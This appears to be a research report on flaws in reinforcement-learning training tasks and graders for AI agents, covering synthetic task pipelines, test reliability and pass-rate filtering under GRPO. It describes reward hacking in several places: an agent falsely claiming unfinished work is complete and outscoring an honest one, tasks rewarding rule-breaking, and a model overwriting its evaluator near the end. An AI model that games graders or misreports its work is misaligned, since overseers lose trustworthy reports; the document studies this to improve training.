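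500,000 tokens per rollout × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts × 5 uses = $2,400 per task

Erdil and colleagues offered the $2,400 in August 2025 as a projection for about a year later, though Barber and Denain quote it as an estimate of what developers spend. At the time, Erdil and colleagues put the average rollout at around 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), which gives $480. The price per token is what customers paid to use xAI's Grok 4 model, and running the model may cost less.

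If 30% of tasks are flawed and each flawed task wastes all its compute, the average loss is $720 per task at the projected cost and $144 at the 2025 cost. At $100 an hour, avoiding that loss would justify about seven hours of review per task at the projected cost but less than an hour and a half at the 2025 cost, and only if the review removed every flaw. Terminal-Bench 2.0's three hours of review per task did not remove every flaw. Wasted compute alone was therefore too weak an incentive in 2025 to justify even three hours of review, but it is a strong one if costs have risen as projected.

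Task prices offer a rough check on the argument. Erdil and colleagues expected labs to be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, the going rate was still $200 to $2,000. This doesn't refute the forecast, but developers were not yet buying as if compute were the main consideration.

A better reason to check graders is that flawed ones can damage the model. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), which examines graders for simulated apps and office software, cites an experiment in which making half of the training graders too lenient cut the model's true ability by 7 points. Developers would pay a lot to avoid such a loss if they noticed it. But lenient graders inflate rewards during training, so developers need a separate, sound test to notice the loss.

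Developers have the least incentive to fix tasks that reward disobedience. A model that ignores a restriction to finish a task can score higher on every test that doesn't check the restriction. The developer sees no loss, at least until the model ignores a restriction while working for a customer.

### Who reads the rollouts

Developers have an advantage over most benchmark auditors because they have a record of every rollout. Failed runs exposed flaws in SWE-bench Pro that reading the files had missed, and a developer could examine failed runs in the same way for everything it trains on.

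A large training run produces more rollouts than people can read. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Assuming 64 rollouts per task, one pass produces about 1.6 million rollouts. Auriel W, who finds faults by reading rollouts, reports having read thousands in five years. Programs and models must therefore do nearly all of the reading, so it matters which flaws they can recognise.

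Software faults are often easy to spot. In *How flawed RL environments can produce misleading AI agent scores*, Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues describe a test setup that ended 97 of 100 runs of one model at the same point because it counted steps in which the model was only reasoning as steps in which nothing happened. The fault was noticeable because real models don't fail so uniformly.

A false acceptance leaves a rollout that looks like a success. Mukherji and colleagues, who work for the environment vendor Centific, give an example from the company's own products. The task was to check a list of sales deals against pricing sheets and contracts. One agent, built to do the work properly, made 75 tool calls. A second agent made none and wrote a paragraph claiming the work was finished. The grader, a model that judged the final answer against a list of criteria, gave the second agent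 full marks on four criteria and gave the first agent zero on three of those four.

Centific found this because it runs a deliberately dishonest agent on each task before any real model trains on it. The dishonest agent beat the honest one on 13 of 16 tasks. These figures are unverified and come from the company, which sells this kind of auditing. Centific says it caught the flaws before delivery, so the figures are evidence of how bad a draft can be before anyone tests it for exploits. Mukherji and colleagues warn labs that in a large purchase a weak environment looks like all the others.

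A developer that finds a flaw can repair or drop the task before the next training run. Benchmark maintainers can do this too, but each change makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Throughout the eighteen months between the release of SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's audit of it, developers reported scores that included the unfair tasks.

Active repair can greatly reduce the number of impossible tasks. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) describes a system that builds simulated websites for training, then checks and repairs them automatically. The researchers sampled 120 environments and 720 tasks for each construction method. In unrepaired environments, 12.4% of tasks had passed the internal feasibility check even though a separate analysis program and the researchers judged them infeasible. After repair, the figure was 2.3%. This result covers only whether a task is possible,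 and a possible task can still have a bad grader. But it is good evidence that a developer who uses such tools could have far fewer impossible tasks than an old, unmaintained benchmark.

### Tens of thousands of tasks, and more

The screening of SWE-bench Verified would be hard to repeat at the size of a training collection. For DeepSeek to have 24,667 tasks that passed the same process, with the same 68.3% of candidates failing, it would have needed about 78,000 candidates and 233,000 separate reviews. That is 46 times the work that the 93 developers did for SWE-bench Verified.

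There are few other public figures on the size of private collections, and none of them describes a whole training mix:

- Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, at around $20,000 each, to train an agent that uses a browser.
- The Verge's feature *Feeding the machine* quotes people in the data industry who say that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer.
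- Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. If all of it went on tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. The real number would be lower, since simulated applications and exclusive contracts cost extra.

Having many environments doesn't by itself prove that a lab neglected their quality, because a large budget can pay for a lot of checking. Workers told The Verge that it is not unusual to spend 10 hours or more on a single rubric. At 10 hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or $100 million at $100 an hour. A lab with a billion-dollar budget could afford this.

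Finding and supervising the people is harder. Kourabi and Patel say that almost all of the more than 35 companies selling environments are young firms with fewer than 20 employees, and they believe Anthropic alone works with over a dozen vendors. Anthropic apparently requires these vendors to use particular software frameworks in most fields, which should prevent some setup faults but does not prevent badly written tests. The bigger suppliers have grown fast. The head of Handshake, a careers network that began selling training data in 2025, told The Verge that the new business had grown from three people to 150 in five months.

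The contractors who write the tasks are hard to supervise too. One researcher told Barber and Denain that labs struggle to make sure contractors aren't "just using LLMs". Futurism reports that a spokeswoman for Mercor, another large supplier, said the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI models' output. Some tasks that labs buy as expert work may therefore be partly written by AI.

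The evidence of time pressure is weaker. *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes magazine reporting on contractors who learned at seven in the evening that work was coming and swapped tips on staying awake. The reporting covers data work in general, and tired people may still write good tasks. Anthropic's admission that it produced environments faster than it vetted them is stronger evidence.

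Curators are also under pressure because tasks have to keep getting harder. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that an expert who helped train o3 could write three or four linguistics tasks a week that the model failed, but found this more difficult once GPT-5 came out. An expert who spends most of the week finding a hard enough task has less time to check the grader, and a faulty grader also makes a task look hard.

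### Simulated applications

Most benchmark audits cover coding tasks, which run in real software that people have used for years. A private training mix also contains imitations of office programs and websites, built only for training. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that a model writes the site with little human checking. The researcher said that many useless environments are in circulation as a result. More faithful copies exist, but one interviewee mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a copy of a complex product such as the chat program Slack.

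Auriel W's account agrees with this. She says the environments that vendors pitch crash at random, contain plainly broken code and fail under very light use. Some faults are subtler. A simulated service may return a default value when a request takes too long, so the model never learns to retry. A customer-support environment may reward the agent for marking a complaint as resolved, whether or not anyone has solved the customer's problem. Auriel W calls such failures common, but she would throw away much of what she describes, so her account is better evidence of what vendors offer than of what finished models are trained on.

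She also writes that if the environment's failure rate is above 5%, the problem lies in the environment software and not in the model, and the team should fix the software first. This is a working rule from experience, not a measured flaw rate or an estimate of what share of real environments would meet it. It also concerns software failures, and bad tests can run without causing any.

A check in *ProbeAgent* (2026) shows why the difference matters. The researchers classified 940 failed attempts by agents in a research collection of environments and attributed 3.1% of them to faults in the surrounding software. The figure would probably be even lower as a share of all attempts, so this collection would likely pass Auriel W's rule. But when the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen environments by hand, they found flaws in six (30%). One had a wrong expected answer, and the other five had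 instructions that left the output format ambiguous. In some environments, the grader required exact spacing that the instruction never specified. With only 20 environments, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 15 to 52%, but even its low end is well above 5%.

Graders for computer use are unreliable on public benchmarks as well. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites a review of 150 attempts that the graders of five such benchmarks had marked as failures, and 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. This is a share of attempts marked as failures, so it can't be compared directly with a share of tasks. Still, it suggests there is no reason to expect fewer false rejections in simulated applications than in code.

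Private environments also lack the public's help in finding faults. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI credited Tao Lin, who was not one of the authors, with first pointing out many of the problems in the original SWE-bench. Outside users also run benchmarks on their own machines. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own systems, which leaves out 16.

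This help is limited. SWE-bench Verified was among the most widely used coding benchmarks, yet nearly impossible tasks remained in it after a year and a half. A private environment may also have several users, because vendors sell some environments to more than one lab, and each buyer can report faults. Exclusive contracts, which cost four to five times as much, rule out reports from other buyers. The lack of outside users probably makes private collections somewhat worse, but careful work by the developer's own staff could easily make up for it.

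### Repository histories and fresh writing

Where a task comes from may matter more than who checks it. In SWE-bench, the description is a bug report written before the fix existed, and the tests come from a programmer who already knew the fix and wrote them to protect the project, not to judge other people's solutions. The scikit-learn warning and the `get_annotation` import both result from this.

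Any collection built in the same way has the same mismatch, and keeping the tasks secret does not fix it. Kourabi and Patel describe the method used for SWE-rebench, a public collection, and expect labs to use a similar one. A program starts with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and keeps those that come with a bug description and new tests. A model then writes installation instructions, and the program runs the same kind of before-and-after check that SWE-Gym's tasks passed. This leaves 21,336 tasks.

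That check doesn't test any other correct solution, and roughly 40 to 55% of SWE-Gym's tasks can reject one. If a developer mines repositories automatically without further review, that range is a better guess for false rejection in its coding tasks than the 16.4% floor from SWE-bench Verified, which is based on a stricter standard. Using private repositories probably doesn't help. Kourabi and Patel believe companies are buying defunct start-ups for their code, and a small team that settles things in conversation may well write even less detailed bug reports than an open-source project.

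An expert who writes a task from scratch can make the instruction and the grader match. OpenAI drew this lesson from its own audit and pointed to GDPval, its collection of professional tasks, where experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach it called resource-intensive. A single pass in training can produce over a million rollouts, too many for people to grade, so someone still has to turn the expert's judgement into a program or a rubric.

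This step introduces flaws of its own. Each task in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark has its own grading program. *Veritas* reports that 27 of the 82 graders examined (33%) accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one when the researchers ran test answers through them. One grader was supposed to check a list of genes that behave differently between two samples. It checked only for the genes that belonged on the list, so an agent was not penalized for adding wrong ones. The 33% rate is close to the 34% for DeepSWE's hand-written checks.

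Writing tasks from scratch seems to remove one cause of false rejection, a mismatch between an old bug report and someone else's tests, but it doesn't seem to make the overall flaw rate low. Experts forget to state formats that seem obvious to them, and they write graders with the right answer in mind, so they overlook wrong answers that would also pass. A lab can reduce both problems by having a second person solve each task blind and having an agent try to pass the grader by cheating, and some vendors say they do this. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of tasks gets either check.

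## Tasks and tests generated by models

A developer who can't find enough experts can have programs and models write the tasks. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made 50,137 coding tasks for about $1,360 and 20 hours of one person's work, although that money covered written descriptions for only 10,000 of them. Describing all of them would still keep the cost to a few cents per task, while labs usually pay vendors $200 to $2,000 per task. A task is synthetic if a program or model generated any part of it (the instruction, the environment, the bug or the tests), and each part can have its own kinds of flaws.

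### Breaking code that works

SWE-smith starts from working code. Suppose `slugify` returns an empty string for an empty title, and the project has a test for this. A program deletes the line that handles empty titles, so the test fails. A model then writes a bug report based on the deleted line, the test and the error message. The original code is the reference solution.

Yang and colleagues created tasks by introducing bugs into 128 Python repositories. They used a program to make random edits, and they told a model to plant mistakes, rewrite functions from scratch or undo old code changes. They also combined several bugs into one task. They kept a candidate only if it broke at least one test that had passed before, and about half did.

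This method avoids a major cause of false rejections in SWE-bench. The tests are older than the bug, so they seldom depend on a name that a programmer chose while fixing it. Bugs created by undoing an old change are probably the exception, because undoing the change can remove functions that the tests call by name.

The weak point is the bug report, which the model writes from the code change, the output of the test run and the text of one randomly chosen failing test. But the median task has six failing tests, and the 10,092 tasks with combined bugs have a median of 15. If the report describes only one of two combined bugs, the tests will reject a solution that fixes only that one, as happened in SWE-bench Verified.

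A less obvious risk with the rewritten functions is that tests may falsely reject correct solutions. The model writes its own version of a function from only the header and documentation, and the pipeline records a bug when that version fails a test. Some of these bugs are real mistakes, but others may be reasonable readings of the documentation that differ from the original in some unstated detail. In those cases, the task is fair only if the report states the missing detail.

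In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) tried to create bugs more like the ones programmers make by accident. They asked an AI agent to add a new feature to one of the SWE-smith repositories and kept the result if it broke an existing test. The 785 tasks in their comparison involve changes to 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for SWE-smith. The known fix, restoring the original code, is a poor guide to the right answer because it would delete the new feature along with the bug and still pass the old tests. A feature can also change some behaviour on purpose, in which case the old test is out of date and the code has no bug to fix.

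In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to insert bugs by showing it 13,407 real fixes in reverse. For 94.0% of the code versions they targeted, the better of their two systems produced a usable bug (one that broke a test and wasn't trivial) within five attempts. Engineers who compared its bugs with real ones found the generated bug more realistic 61.2% of the time. Neither figure measures whether the tests grade solutions correctly.

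Four AI models solved 17 to 37% of these tasks. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are nearly as hard as ones experts design. But incomplete bug reports would also lower the solve rate. In SWE-Gym, tests that reject correct solutions were far more common among tasks that a model never solved.

### Turning a commit into a task

A commit is a saved change in a project's history, and most commits have no bug report attached. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, turned them into tasks in four steps:

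1. Filters select small code changes, with at most 100 edited lines outside the tests.
2. A program installs the project as it was at the time and looks for tests that fail before the change and pass after it.
3. If there are none, a model writes some, with the correct patch in view.
4. A model writes the description from the commit message, the patch and the test results.

This produced 8,135 tasks. After removing projects that also appear in SWE-bench, Jain and colleagues had 4,578 tasks from ten repositories.

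The model that writes the description can see the tests, so it can include what they require, which the author of an old bug report could not. But its instructions are not to reveal the solution and, if several tests fail, to focus on the most informative one or a subset. The description is therefore likely to omit some requirements, even though the grader can still run all of those tests.

Jain and colleagues found that models trained on tasks with synthetic descriptions did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as models trained on real bug reports (27.8% and 28.0%). This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful, but weak evidence that the grading is fair, because the models learned by imitating successful rollouts. If the tests rejected a correct rollout, it was left out of the training data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model would have been penalized for it.

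The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a stricter process, used by the developer KwaiKAT. A model writes each description in three parts: the problem, the requirements that the tests impose, and the names and data formats that a solution must use. Another check removes descriptions that are still unclear. KwaiKAT also deletes the project's history so that a model attempting the task can't look up the fix in later commits, a form of cheating that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned. It accepts an environment if more than 90% of the expected tests load and the results are repeatable. Some accepted environments may therefore be missing tests, which would make their graders more lenient.

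An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests how well it works to spell out the tests' requirements in the task description. They took SWE-Gym tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions and added the missing requirement. They accepted a repair only if two models agreed that it didn't give away the solution and the task then passed their audit. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded. On average, the model solved a repaired task about two more times in eight attempts, while results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one case, a single added sentence took a task from zero successes to seven. These tasks were already known to be flawed, so new descriptions written for ordinary commits should go wrong less often.

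Developers have published some figures for the size of such collections:

- KwaiKAT reports more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.
- Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, report 807,693 environments built from GitHub code changes. The agent that builds them repeatedly tests its own work, and a separate step looks for signs that it has cheated.
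- The report on the open-weight model GLM-5, *GLM-5* (2026), gives a figure of more than 10,000 environments in nine languages, and describes a second pipeline that generates command-line tasks.

The first and third use real code changes, as SWE-Universe does, but developers also create tasks by inserting bugs. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes using SWE-smith's software to generate extra tasks in environments its developer had already built. These figures measure what the pipelines produced, and a training mix may leave out some of those tasks or use some much more than others.

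### Tests written by a model

Models can also write extra tests for an existing task, which should reduce false acceptance. The danger is that the new tests are wrong.

Rajan tried this on 11 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified audit. A model wrote tests meant to catch the wrong patches that had passed, and a model acting as judge read each test and assessed whether it would work. The judge rated 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran a sample of eight approved tests. Six failed on the reference solution, one could not run because of how the test file was organised, and one worked as intended. One of the six was written as if Django's `escape()` function turned HTML codes into ordinary characters, when it does the opposite. The judge had assessed what each test was supposed to check and did not detect that the test itself was broken.

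Rajan therefore added a step that ran every new test on the reference solution before the judge saw it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Discarding these tests without replacing them would have left only 3 of the 11 tasks repaired. Letting the model try again raised the number to 9. A plain request for more tests worked as well as a prompt that asked for different kinds of tests.

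The figure of 3 is a projection based on inconsistent numbers. Rajan applies the count of 65 out of 105 to the earlier run as well, although that run produced only 87 tests. The 9 repairs are also only partly confirmed. Execution showed that the new tests accept the reference solution, but the judge's assessment is the only evidence that they block the wrong patches.

The 61.9% failure rate is for first drafts, and a pipeline that runs its tests on the reference solution discards the drafts that fail. The figure therefore doesn't measure the flaw rate of finished synthetic tasks. It also comes from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and newer models probably write fewer broken tests. It is still a strong reason to distrust any collection in which models wrote the tests and only other models checked them.

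### What a reference solution can check

Nearly all the coding pipelines above rely on the before-and-after check that SWE-Gym's tasks passed. *MEnvAgent* (2026) expresses this check formally. Let *C* be the set of correct solutions and *A* the set of solutions that the tests accept. False rejections are the solutions in *C* but not in *A*, and false acceptances are those in *A* but not in *C*. The check establishes only that the tests accept one member of *C*, the reference solution, and reject one wrong program, the unfixed code.

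Suppose the reference solution for `slugify` contains the line `if not title: return ""`. In Python, this handles both an empty title and a missing one (`None`), so the reference solution passes the unfair test that calls the function with `None`. A solution that instead checks `if title == ""` follows the instruction just as well but fails the test.

The grader with only the empty-title test also passes the check, because the reference solution passes that test and the unfixed code crashes on it. This grader rewards a function that always returns an empty string.

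Tests that a model writes while it can see the reference solution are especially likely to reject other correct solutions, because the model can copy details of that solution that the task doesn't require. Retrying until the reference solution passes doesn't filter these tests out.

Finding false rejections requires a second, different correct solution, and finding false acceptances requires wrong solutions. Zhang and colleagues used both when they wrote extra tests for SWE-Gym. They kept a new test only if it accepted the reference solution and every other passing patch they had not labelled wrong. The remaining 493 tests, covering 143 tasks, caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches they had found. Avoiding new false rejections evidently made it harder to remove false acceptances.

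If a model writes the whole task, the reference solution may be wrong too. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a set of programming-contest tasks for which models wrote the problems, solutions and tests. People checked 150 of the tasks and found that 12.7% had a wrong reference solution and 10% were not well defined. Checking tests against a wrong reference solution can lead to approving bad tests and discarding good ones.

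### Generated applications

A developer can generate a whole application to train a model for office work. A model writes a small ordering system, fills it with invented customers, and writes a task such as "move order 1182 to next Tuesday". After the model in training attempts the task, a program compares the final database with the expected one.

Generating a task and its tests together avoids the mismatch between old bug reports and later tests. A self-contained application also doesn't change when outside websites do. But the application, data, instruction and checker can contradict one another. If one model wrote all four, the same misunderstanding can also affect them all, making them consistent but wrong.

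KwaiKAT generates such tasks by starting from real ones and changing details, adding restrictions or chaining several tools together. It produced millions of candidates and kept more than 100,000. In early versions, some tasks called functions that did not exist, and some rollouts contradicted the stored data. The team found that these faults could accumulate and spread as the system grew, so it now checks the services, then checks each task's format and success criteria, and finally runs the task and its scoring in a sandbox.

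*Gym-Anything* (2026) pairs the agent that builds an environment with an independent agent that audits it. The auditor checks whether the instruction is detailed enough and whether it matches a screenshot of the start. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments and examined 1,000 tasks in 100 of them for blocked tasks, which the model can't finish because of a fault in the environment.

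*Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) tested whether tasks were possible by running 24 different agents on each one, and each task was solved by at least one agent. This is better evidence that the reward is attainable than a single reference solution. But tasks with lenient checkers can also pass this test, because accepting wrong answers makes it easier for at least one of the 24 agents to succeed.

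The developer Reflection describes some of the most thorough filters in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its tool-use tasks came from vendors and a public collection. When a reference solution was available, replaying it had to earn full reward, and doing nothing had to earn none. Reflection also removed tasks whose graders required something the instruction didn't state. For another group of tasks, graded against rubrics, one model judged whether the work met the criteria and another judged whether it achieved the underlying goal. If the two disagreed, Reflection treated the task as suspect. These filters target both kinds of grading error, but several depend on model judges, which can miss broken graders, as Rajan's did.

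### A thousand tasks from twenty templates

A template is a pattern that a program turns into many tasks by changing names, dates or amounts. If 50 rescheduling tasks share a checker that confuses the day with the month, the same fault can affect all 50. Similarly, 94% of the wrong expected outputs in *X-Coder* came from a single fault. When a problem asked for a function but did not specify its input and output in the standard form, the pipeline generated tests that expected an empty result. Shared faults like this are easy to fix once someone finds them. In this case, the researchers added one filter to remove the faulty tests.

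They also make a large collection much less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of tasks per template, and ρ (rho) measures how similar tasks from the same template are in being flawed or sound. ρ is 0 when they are no more alike than tasks from different templates, and 1 when a template's tasks are either all flawed or all sound. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would carry the same information.

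Suppose an audit covers 1,000 tasks generated from 20 templates, with 50 tasks each, and ρ, the correlation between flaws in tasks from the same template, is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 tasks provide about as much information as 39 independent ones. If the auditor finds flaws in 30% of the tasks, treating them as independent would give a 95% interval of 27 to 33%. Accounting for the correlation widens the interval to roughly 16 to 44%.

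An auditor who has read all 1,000 tasks knows the flaw rate of that collection. The wide interval is for the flaw rate across other templates made in the same way, which is the rate that matters when someone applies a public result to a private collection. Reading more tasks from the same templates barely narrows it. Two tasks from each template, 40 in all, would give about as much information as 27 independent tasks, and reading the other 960 would add the equivalent of only 12 more.

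Real collections are heavily clustered too. SWE-smith has an average of 381 tasks per repository, and 2,277 from the data-analysis library pandas alone. The 4,578 R2E-Gym tasks come from ten repositories. Tasks from one repository probably have less in common than tasks from one template, but in clusters this large even a slight resemblance matters. If ρ were only 0.02, those 4,578 tasks would provide about as much information as 450 independent ones. Rajan's 105 tests were all for 11 tasks, so the 61.9% is also less precise than it would be with 105 independent tests.

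Using more repositories helps, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a collection drawn from 5,200. But a pipeline usually gives its model the same instructions for writing every task description, so a fault in those instructions can affect tasks from all the repositories. A private pipeline's flaw rate could be far above any public figure if it has such a fault, or far below if its developer has found and fixed it.

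## How filtering by results changes the share

Before training, developers usually run a model several times on each task that a pipeline or vendor delivers, then keep or drop the task according to its pass rate, the share of rollouts that the grader accepts. This outcome filtering avoids using compute on tasks that are too hard or too easy to teach the model anything. It also changes the share of flawed tasks among those kept, because a bad grader raises or lowers the pass rate.

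### Why uniform results teach nothing

GRPO, the training algorithm in the `slugify` example, compares each rollout only with the others in its group. Suppose a share *p* of the rollouts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The average reward is then *p*, and the variance is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The standard deviation is the square root of that, which gives these advantages:

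- accepted rollout: (1 − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = √((1 − *p*)/*p*)
- rejected rollout: −*p* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)) = −√(*p*/(1 − *p*))

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the same two formulas. Ignoring the signs, the average size of an advantage in the group is

*p* × √((1 − *p*)/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 2√(*p*(1 − *p*))

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Is Better*, prove this as a total over the group and use it to approximate how strongly one task moves the model. It peaks at 1 when half the rollouts pass and shrinks toward zero at both ends. When all the rollouts pass or all fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (Software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

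| Rollouts accepted | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 | +7.94 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 1 in 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 in 10 | +0.65 | −1.53 | 0.92 |
| All or none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two terms in the sum are equal, so the accepted rollouts together always carry as much weight as the rejected ones. If one rollout in 64 passes, it carries as much weight as the 63 failures combined. If it passed by breaking a rule, half the task's weight reinforces the violation, and the other half discourages the failed rollouts, some of which may have followed the rules.

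Some variants of GRPO weight rare successes differently. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which makes a task's weight proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). A task with one success in 64 then has about 6% of the weight of a task that half the rollouts pass, compared with 25% under GRPO. Dai and colleagues instead give hard tasks more weight because they think these deserve more attention. They rescale the advantages so that every group with mixed results has the same total magnitude, which gives a lone success in 64 an advantage of 32, and then add extra weight for difficulty. With both changes, a model averaged 39.8% on six mathematics tests, against 37.6% with GRPO. But giving hard tasks more weight also gives more weight to tasks that only look hard because their graders are broken.

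### Where developers set the limits

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts (1.6% or 0.8%). A developer might also retire a task once its pass rate reaches about 70% and move on to harder ones. These are interviewees' preferences, and labs may use other limits.

Not everyone drops tasks that no rollout passes. One interviewee suggested including some of them, since the model may learn to solve them later in training. The founder of an environment company was warier, because a task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible unless a second person has solved it without seeing the answer.

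Academic researchers have tried much narrower limits. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured pass rates at every training step, using 16 rollouts per task. Of the limits tried on a 3-billion-parameter model, keeping tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% worked best. The model then averaged 30.1% on five mathematics tests, against 26.3% without filtering. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, from 39.6% to 41.8%. Filters that removed only hard tasks or only easy ones did worse than no filter.

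Filtering doesn't always help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a filter that favoured harder tasks. The share of groups in which every rollout passed fell from 14.1% to 6.8%, but the share in which every rollout failed rose from 35.9% to 41.5%. The share with mixed results rose by only 1.7 percentage points, and the model was no more accurate than with plain GRPO. We therefore can't assume that every developer uses the same filter, or that the best one is known.

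*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a filter that kept 2,699 of 36,884 candidate coding tasks, about 7%. The researchers first screened the tasks without running a model, then kept those that a model solved one, two or three times in four attempts. Even after this filtering, about 43% of the groups in one training setup had uniform results. Four attempts give only a rough estimate of a pass rate, and that rate changes as the model learns.

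The number of attempts matters a great deal for flawed tasks. Suppose a model can pass a task only by breaking a rule, and does so in 2% of its rollouts. The chance of seeing at least one pass is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where *n* is the number of rollouts:

| Rollouts used by the filter | Chance that the task passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 128 | 92% |

A developer who requires only one success in 128 rollouts, to avoid losing difficult tasks, will therefore keep nearly all tasks like this one. A filter with a 30% minimum pass rate would almost always remove them, along with valid tasks that are just as hard, because the pass rate alone doesn't distinguish the two.

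### How each kind of flaw fares

Outcome filtering works best against tasks that no rollout can pass. *LongZero* (2026), which has a model write its own training questions about long documents, found that the questions the model always failed were often defective. In some, two documents gave conflicting values for the same fact. *LongZero* kept a question only if the model got it right on some attempts and wrong on others, which left 13.1% of the questions for one model and 17.7% for another. The SWE-Gym audit also supports dropping unsolved tasks, since tests that reject correct solutions were far more common among them.

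Some training methods, however, keep unsolved tasks. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) gives the model the beginning of the reference solution, adjusts its length until about half the rollouts succeed, and later withdraws the help. This more than doubled a very small model's accuracy on hard mathematics problems. In a flawed coding task, though, that beginning might reveal a name like `get_annotation` that the tests require but the description omits. The model would then earn reward, and the flawed task would stay in training.

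Tasks with less severe false rejections also pass the filter. The `slugify` grader with the unfair `None` test accepts two rollouts in eight. This 25% pass rate is well within the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, so the task looks sound and moderately difficult.

Lenient graders push the pass rate up. If a share *c* of rollouts are correct and the grader accepts all of those plus a share *a* of the wrong ones, the pass rate is

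*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

Suppose *a* is 50%. A task that the model really solves 10% of the time then has a pass rate of 55%, and about 82% of its accepted rollouts are wrong. A task that it really solves 60% of the time has a pass rate of 80%, and 25% of its accepted rollouts are wrong. A 70% upper limit on pass rate removes the second task and keeps the first, even though most of the first task's accepted rollouts are wrong. These numbers are invented, but for any given *a*, the higher a lenient task's pass rate, the smaller the share of its accepted rollouts that are wrong.

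*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows how common lenient graders can be before filtering. The study used GPT-5.4 to review 14,399 environments from TMax, a public training collection of command-line tasks. GPT-5.4 rated 35.8% as clean and 40.4% as having a grader too weak to show whether a model had done the task. One grader for a C program that processes log files never checked that the program was written in C.

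They removed the flagged environments and then discarded those that GPT-5.4 failed to solve in two attempts, leaving about 3,500 environments. The second step alone would have kept many environments with weak graders. The audit labels are uncertain and probably too favourable. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged a sample of 120 environments without seeing the labels, it rated 94 of the 105 flagged ones as defective but only 6 of the 15 "clean" ones as clean.

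A model can pass some tasks only by guessing, remembering the answer or breaking a rule. An occasional pass makes such a task look very hard but solvable, so it can survive a filter, and GRPO then reinforces whatever produced the pass. Among tasks that are impossible within the rules, this kind of filter keeps those where the model finds a way around the rules and drops the rest.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 nearly impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which shows that improper passes happen. Memory of Django's release notes seems to explain one of these passes, the `edit_only` case. OpenAI gives no such explanation for the other 30, so some may have been lucky guesses, and some of the tasks may have been fairer than the reviewers thought. The finding doesn't show that any of the 31 passes broke a rule.

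OpenAI found that models from Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI's own, could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions. Models could do the same with private tasks mined from public code, even if nobody has published the tasks themselves. Newly written tasks give a model much less to remember.

Guessing is easiest when there are few possible answers. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that models sometimes reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question through faulty reasoning. Its method keeps a running average of each question's pass rate and gives less weight to successes on very hard or very easy questions. This weakens the effect of lucky guesses, but also that of real successes on hard questions.

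The pass rate measured at the start of training can also become out of date. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts to cheat failed and it stopped trying, but later it succeeded. This happened most readily when honest success was rare. So if a developer retries unsolved tasks later in training and one has begun to pass, the model may have become more capable or may have learned to cheat. If it learned to cheat, retiring the task at a 70% pass rate would be too late, because the model would already be cheating in most of its rollouts.

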